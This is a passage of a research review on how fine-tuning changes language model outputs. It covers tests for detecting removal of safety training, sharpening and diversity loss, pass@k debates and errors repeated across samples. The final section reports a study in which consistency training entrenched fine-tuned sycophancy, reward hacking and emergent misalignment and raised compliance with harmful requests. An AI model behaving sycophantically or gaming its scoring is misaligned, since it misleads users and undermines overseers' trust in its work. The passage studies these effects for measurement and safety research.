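The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the two score distributions that the developer is willing to ignore. If the difference is no larger than $\varepsilon$, $S$ averages at most 1 and no strategy gains wealth on average. The chance that wealth *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, so the test reports a change when wealth reaches 20. Wealth that grows by 1% per prompt gets there after about 300 prompts.

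Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to undo their safety training, and saved ten copies of each during fine-tuning. With its tolerance set to zero, the test detected even the least altered copies of Llama 3 8B within 2,000 samples in almost 80% of trials, and it needed fewer samples to detect the more altered copies. When both sets of responses came from the same model, the test raised a false alarm in fewer than 5% of trials.

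A test that compares only the overall distribution of scores before and after fine-tuning can't find reversals. If right answers score 1 and wrong answers score 0, and as many answers change from wrong to right as from right to wrong, the two distributions are identical.

### A protocol for before-and-after comparisons

1. **Fix the conditions.** Choose the questions, prompts, temperature, grading method and smallest change of interest before sampling. If the model can reason before it answers, test it with reasoning on and off. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen3.5 9B on medical advice that was up to three-quarters harmful. With reasoning on, its answers to questions about self-interest and safety looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful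 share rose.

2. **Measure the noise.** Draw $K$ samples per question from each version, in mixed order, and a second set from the old version. Run the whole analysis on the two sets from the old version first. Kaplan calls this a *null test*, and it should find no difference beyond the expected rate of false alarms.

3. **Report accuracy.** Give the average change with a 95% interval. Compute the standard error from one difference per question, since repeated samples of a question aren't independent questions. Treat paraphrases, or questions about the same passage, as one group. Miller found that ignoring such groups made the standard error on one reading test three times too small. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, handles paired comparisons and repeated samples.

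4. **Report reversals.** Select candidates with one batch and test them with another, using Fisher's test and a correction for the number of candidates. Count reversals in each direction, and list questions with too little data separately from those shown to be stable. Call a question stable only if it passes an equivalence test, with the smallest change of interest from step 1 as the margin.

5. **Report calibration.** Read confidence the same way in both versions, and give the ECE and the average confidence minus accuracy. For an interval around each change, use the paired bootstrap of Steyvers and colleagues: draw questions at random with replacement, keep both versions' results for each question together, recompute the change, and repeat many times.

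6. **Report discrimination.** Give AUROC for right against wrong answers with the same kind of interval, for all questions and for those where both versions gave the same answer. For yes-or-no tasks, add $d'$ and the criterion $c$. Publish the counts of right and wrong answers for every question, so that others can repeat the analysis with a different cutoff.

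## Does fine-tuning make answers more consistent, and are consistent answers more often right?

When researchers ask the same question many times, a fine-tuned model often gives the same answer each time, while its base model gives several. This helps if the answer is right, but if it is wrong, the fine-tuned model repeats the mistake every time.

### How sharpening makes answers uniform

Suppose a model answers two questions with two options each, and is right 70% of the time on one and 30% of the time on the other. Two answers sampled for the same question disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the success rate, so they agree 58% of the time on both questions. *Sharpening* is any change that makes the most likely answer to a question even more likely. The table shows a partial sharpening, which doubles the log-odds of every answer, and a complete one.

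| | Before | Partly sharpened | Completely sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rates | 70%, 30% | 84%, 16% | 100%, 0% |
| Average accuracy | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance that two samples agree | 58% | 74% | 100% |
| Chance that at least one of ten samples is right | 99% | 91% | 50% |

After complete sharpening, the model always gets one question right and always gets the other wrong. Neither question counts as a reversal, because neither success rate crosses 50%.

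Sharpening raises accuracy if the model's most common answer is right on most questions. If a model answers two questions correctly 70% of the time and a third 30% of the time, and its most common answer to the third is wrong, complete sharpening raises its average accuracy from 57% to 67%. With one question of the first kind and two of the second, accuracy falls from 43% to 33%. A majority vote over many samples has the same effect without training because it also returns the most common answer, so it adds nothing to a completely sharpened model.

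### Training that raises agreement

In *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) trained small models using the models' own agreement instead of an answer key. Three copies of a model answered a question, read one another's reasoning and answered again. The researchers labelled the responses that matched the final majority as preferred and the rest as rejected, then trained the model on these labels with DPO and similar methods. On questions the model usually gets wrong, this training tends to reward the wrong answer.

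Before training, three copies of a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model all agreed on 13.4% of grade-school mathematics problems. After training, they all agreed on 43.4%, and the accuracy of a single response rose from 23% to about 45%. Both gains probably come partly from fewer responses being cut off. Samanta and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, and the share with no readable answer fell from 13.8% to 0.6%. An unfinished response can't be right or match another answer, so having fewer of them raises both accuracy and agreement. However, the researchers report that the improvements persisted without the token limit.

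Training on majority answers can also lower accuracy. When the researchers used GRPO to reward answers that matched a simple vote, with no debate, accuracy on the same benchmark rose by 24.5 points in the Qwen model but fell by 22.3 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 13.5 in an 8-billion-parameter one. DPO on simple votes also raised accuracy in all four models they tested, so debate may not be what prevented such losses.

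Agreement can rise without a gain in accuracy. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) used GRPO to train two small models on medical calculations. They then gave each model's reasoning, with explicit answers removed, to five other models. With reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the five agreed with one another 11% of the time before training and 39% after, but their average accuracy went from 30% to 29%. With reasoning from the second trained model, a Llama model, agreement rose from 25% to 46% and accuracy from 25% to 44%. These figures measure agreement between models, not between repeated samples from one model.

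Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, measured agreement between repeated samples at different stages of training. They drew 48 samples on each of 100 competition mathematics problems from three versions of each model: the base model, a version they fine-tuned on worked solutions, and the developer's released version.

| Model | Agreement rate (base → SFT → released) | Different answers per problem |
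|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 19.6% → 36.7% → 70.1% | 26.3 → 8.4 → 2.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 19.4% → 48.4% → 69.5% | 27.1 → 6.5 → 2.1 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 7.4% → 11.4% → 10.5% | 14.0 → 28.6 → 9.8 |

The released versions didn't start from Li and colleagues' SFT versions, so the arrows compare three models with a common base rather than three steps of one training run. Qwen3's developer trained the released models of these sizes by distillation from larger models, not by reinforcement learning. The released DeepSeekMath model went through GRPO and gave far fewer distinct answers than the SFT version, but its agreement rate was no higher.

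The Qwen3 models also became more consistent across different wordings of the same problem. The researchers wrote three paraphrases of each problem and drew 16 samples for each paraphrase. The base version of Qwen3 4B solved at least one paraphrase for 53% of the problems and all three for 26%. The released version solved at least one for 89% and all three for 84%.

### What uniform answers cost

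Majority voting helps less when a model's answers are more uniform. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) drew 16 responses per prompt from 13 versions of Olmo 3 7B on 15 tasks. On grade-school mathematics, the base model got 56% right with a single greedy answer, and voting added 24 percentage points. The Think version, which reasons before it answers, got 93% right, and voting added 0.4 points.

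The Think model had little to gain from voting. Depending on the model, at least one of the 16 responses was right on 94% to 97% of the problems, and a vote can't succeed where every response is wrong. Voting could have added at most about 4 points for the Think model, compared with about 40 for the base model. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think model's small gain to the similarity of its correct responses, but a vote counts only final answers, so that similarity doesn't affect the result. A single answer from the Think model was still more accurate than a vote over 16 answers from the base model.

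Comparing equally accurate models is fairer. Two versions of Olmo 3 each got about 49% of algebra problems right when they answered once. Voting among several answers added 15 percentage points for the version trained with reinforcement learning alone, but only 7 for the Think version with its reasoning suppressed.

The training data seem to matter as much as the method. Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity as the average difference in meaning between responses to the same prompt. The Think version lost 62% of the base model's diversity during SFT, which used reasoning written by only two other models. The Instruct version, whose SFT data came from more sources, lost 38% during SFT and another 23% during DPO. Models trained with reinforcement learning alone kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but they were much less accurate than the Think version. Suppressing the Think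 model's reasoning didn't restore its diversity, so the loss is in the weights and doesn't come only from reasoning before answering.

### Does RLVR add ability or concentrate it?

The chance that at least one of $k$ samples is right is called *pass@k*. For a question with a success rate of $p$, it is $1-(1-p)^k$, so pass@1 is the success rate itself. If a researcher has drawn $N$ samples and $n$ of them are right, the standard estimate is

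$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\binom{N-n}{k}\Big/\binom{N}{k}$$

The fraction is the share of possible groups of $k$ samples that contain no right answer. If two of ten samples are right, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no right answer, so pass@3 is $1-56/120$, or 53%.

A model can have a higher pass@1 than another model but a lower pass@k. On HumanEval, a programming benchmark, the Think version of Olmo 3 solved 87.7% of the problems with one sample, while the Instruct version solved 81.2%. With 16 samples, the Instruct version solved 98.2% and the Think version solved 95.7%.

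Researchers use such comparisons to study how RLVR changes a model. If the base model catches up with the trained one at large $k$, it was already able to produce the right answers, and training only made them more frequent. If the trained model stays ahead, it may have learned to solve new problems.

Yue and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* that reinforcement learning mostly makes it easier to find solutions the base model can already produce. According to Li and colleagues' summary, it raises pass@1 but not pass@k at large $k$. Yuan and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reinforcement learning can teach a model new skills by combining old ones. Their evidence comes from controlled tasks.

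Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, found signs of concentration even on the training questions. They trained a Llama model and a Qwen model of 7 to 8 billion parameters with GRPO on mathematics problems. In each pass over the data, the model gave 16 responses per question, and the researchers counted the questions it had answered correctly at least once so far. They compared this count with the count from the same number of responses by the model before training. The model in training had solved more questions at first, but fewer by the end.

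After GRPO training, the model's answers to questions it hadn't solved were less varied than the original model's. GRPO doesn't update the model on a question when all its responses are wrong, so training on the unsolved questions doesn't explain the drop. Song and colleagues infer that the narrowing on solved questions had spread to unsolved ones, which fits Tomihari's account of how certainty spreads between contexts.

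This loss isn't inevitable. Song and colleagues added a bonus for rare answers to the usual training signal. If the model has given answer $a$ to question $x$ a total of $N(x,a)$ times, the bonus is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{N(x,a)}}-b_0$$

With $b_0 = 0.5$, the bonus is positive for an answer the model has given fewer than four times and negative for one it has given more often. On new questions, this method and another that penalised repeated answers within a batch did better than ordinary GRPO at nearly every $k$ from 1 to 32.

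Li and colleagues found gains at much larger $k$. They pooled 224 attempts at each problem, including attempts at paraphrases, translations and versions with different numbers, and counted the problem as solved if any attempt was right. On problems from AIME, a difficult competition, Qwen3 4B solved 47% as a base model, 77% after their SFT and 90% in its released version. For Qwen3 8B, the figures were 55%, 83% and 90%. Both base models already solved at least 98% of problems from an easier competition, so training could do little there except make right answers more frequent.

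These gains don't settle the dispute about RLVR, because the Qwen3 models learned from stronger models, whose solutions may have contained methods the base models lacked. The only model in the study trained with reinforcement learning was the released DeepSeekMath. With one sample, it was more accurate than Li and colleagues' SFT version, but it was no better at large $k$. It also started from a different SFT model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

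Whether an ability looks new also depends on $k$, the number of samples drawn. Suppose a base model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, and training raises this to one in two. The base model's pass@512 is 5%, so a researcher who draws 512 samples would probably conclude that the trained model has learned something new. With 100,000 samples, the base model would almost certainly succeed, and the same training would seem to have concentrated probability on answers the model could already produce. A user who draws only a few samples gets the same benefit under either interpretation.

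When $k$ is very large, a model can also get a right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 20% chance of at least one right answer in 224 attempts and a 40% chance in 512. To show that a base model can really solve a problem, researchers need to check the reasoning behind its rare right answers.

### When every sample gives the same wrong answer

Agreement between a model's repeated answers can reveal doubtful ones only if the model doesn't make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model answers two questions, each with two options, and is right 90% of the time on the first and 40% on the second. Its most common answer then appears 90% of the time on the first question and 60% on the second, so the lower agreement correctly marks the second answer as doubtful. If the model is sharpened until it always gives its most common answer, agreement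 rises to 100% on both questions and no longer shows which answer is doubtful.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, builds on three studies of errors that a model repeats across samples. According to his summary, Tan and colleagues (2025) drew 15 samples per question and defined a *self-consistent error* as a case in which every sample gave the same wrong answer as greedy decoding. Semantic entropy detected other errors with an AUROC of 0.88, but self-consistent errors with only 0.46. A value below 0.5 makes sense because a self-consistent error has zero entropy, and a right answer's entropy can't be lower. These errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones.

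Ding (2026) found that GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, even when more than 80% of its answers to a question matched. Some of this agreement came only from a preference for an option's position, since shuffling the options reduced the accuracy of majority votes from 50% to 29%. The figures are approximate because the data came from students' runs that didn't record exact model versions.

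Bahuguna (2026) found that majority voting lowered the success rate on 57% of GPQA-Diamond questions for one small model and on 66% for another. Voting lowers the success rate on questions where the right answer is in the minority. For example, on a question with two options, a vote over three samples turns a success rate of $p$ into $3p^2-2p^3$, so a rate of 70% rises to 78% but a rate of 30% falls to 22%.

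Althoubi tested whether reasoning makes wrong answers more alike. He used Qwen3 8B and 32B, which can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights, and drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks. He measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the particular wrong answer $a$, the *collision index* is

$$C=\sum_a\frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

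For example, if three of five wrong answers are "12" and two are "15", $C$ is $(6+2)/20 = 0.4$. The table gives the average $C$ over questions with at least two wrong answers, first without reasoning and then with it.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 → 0.51 | 0.30 → 0.49 |
| AIME (difficult competition) | 0.14 → 0.26 | 0.10 → 0.19 |
| AMC (easier competition) | 0.22 → 0.25 | 0.16 → 0.59 |
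| GPQA-Diamond | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.61 → 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 → 0.75 | 0.59 → 0.77 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons. Reasoning also made the models more accurate, so they got fewer questions wrong, and those questions were probably harder. That alone might have raised the index, so Althoubi repeated the analysis using only questions where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough questions left, by a median of 0.12.

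This experiment shows the effect of reasoning while a model answers, not the effect of the training that taught it to reason. Comparisons between models give some evidence that this training has a similar effect. On MATH-500, each of the four reasoning models in the study had a higher collision index than any of the four non-reasoning ones. This evidence is limited because both groups include the same two Qwen3 models, run in different modes, and the other models come from different developers.

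Voting should help less when errors are more uniform, but reasoning also leaves fewer errors for a vote to correct. The Qwen3 models got fewer than half their samples right on an average of 37% of questions without reasoning and 14% with it. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples raised accuracy by 1.1 points for the reasoning models and 3.5 points for the others, but it removed about a quarter of the errors in both groups.

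### Is agreement still evidence of a right answer?

On the whole, answers that most samples share are much more likely to be right, although agreement is a slightly weaker signal when the models reason. On MATH-500, agreement separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.95 for Qwen3 8B and 0.96 for Qwen3 32B without reasoning, and 0.92 and 0.94 with it. On the other four benchmarks together, the values were 0.87 and 0.89 without reasoning, and 0.81 and 0.83 with it.

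Lucky guesses limit how well any such signal can do on multiple-choice questions. Suppose again that a model either knows an answer or guesses at random. If its accuracy is $a$ and its chance of guessing right is $c$, the share of questions it knows is $K=(a-c)/(1-c)$. Its lucky guesses look just like its unlucky ones, so even a perfect signal of what it knows has an AUROC of only

$$\frac{K}{a}+\frac{(1-K)\,c}{2a}$$

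Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA-Diamond right, and each question has four options, so the highest AUROC its agreement could reach is about 0.73. The actual AUROC was 0.61, which is weak, but less weak than it would be if the maximum were 1.

Agreement among a model's answers is least reliable when the model has learned a common mistake. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, Karouzos and colleagues found that majority voting lowered accuracy for every version of Olmo 3 they tested.

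Giving more weight to confident answers doesn't solve this problem. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes with eight models on five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than an ordinary vote after correction for multiple tests. The weighted and ordinary votes gave the same answer 98.5% of the time.

### Training for consistency can entrench bad behaviour

*Consistency training* uses a model's own outputs as targets to teach it to give similar outputs to related prompts or across repeated samples. One example is training on the majority answers from debates. Such training could reinforce bad behaviour that is already consistent.

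In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026), at the UK AI Security Institute, fine-tuned seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to misbehave in one of four ways. They measured how often the bad behaviour occurred before and after applying one of seven kinds of consistency training.

Sycophantic models confirmed a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem. Reward-hacking models exploited flaws in how a task was scored instead of doing the task. Models with *emergent misalignment* had trained on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice, and behaved harmfully in other settings. The remaining models relied on *spurious correlations*, such as a link between the word "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a particular rating.

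Five of the training methods used the model's own responses as new training examples, for instance by choosing the most probable of three responses or asking the model to revise a draft. The other two used pairs of prompts, one with a misleading cue and one without, and trained the model to treat both alike. Activation consistency training (ACT) matched the model's internal activations on the two prompts, and bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) matched its outputs. The table gives the share of all runs in which the bad behaviour became less common, and the average percentage-point change in its rate for the two paired-prompt methods.

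| Behaviour | Runs with less of it | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlations | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but it made sycophancy more common in about three quarters of runs. The reduction in reward hacking may come mostly from the two paired-prompt methods. The paper's overall total is 602 runs, but its totals for the four behaviours add up to 682, which fits if those two methods had 80 runs each. If so, the other five methods reduced reward hacking in only about 53% of their runs, which is close to chance.

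The rise in sycophancy also depended on the starting model. Among the Llama models, it averaged 19.8 points in base models and was close to zero in instruction-tuned ones. Earlier work had found that ACT and BCT can reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how the models behaved before this training. Ordinary models usually answer honestly when a prompt has no misleading cue, so training them to match those answers spreads the honesty to other prompts. Their own models were already sycophantic without a cue, so the training spread sycophancy instead.

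Choosing among several responses could amplify a behaviour too. Suppose 60% of a model's responses are sycophantic and a method keeps the highest-scoring of three. If sycophantic responses always score higher, 94% of the chosen responses will be sycophantic. If they always score lower, the share falls to 22%, and if the score is unrelated to sycophancy, it stays at 60%. In most of the cases Africa and Mani examined, scores were only weakly related to the bad behaviour, so selection should have had little effect.

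In a control experiment, the researchers trained models on a single greedy response per prompt, with no selection. Reward hacking fell by 7.1 points, and sycophancy barely changed. Choosing the most probable of three responses raised sycophancy by 4.2 points, and the researchers conclude that selection is responsible. But asking the model to revise its draft raised sycophancy by 7.8 points, although that method doesn't choose between responses.

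Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy grows under consistency training because it is a stable behaviour, while reward hacking takes many forms that the training can disrupt. They found that an 8-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model gave similar sycophantic responses to the same prompts but very different reward-hacking responses. This comparison between two models doesn't directly measure how stable either behaviour is within one model.

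Consistency training also weakened safeguards that the researchers hadn't set out to change. On StrongREJECT, which measures compliance with harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1, the average score rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and it rose in 489 of 494 runs.
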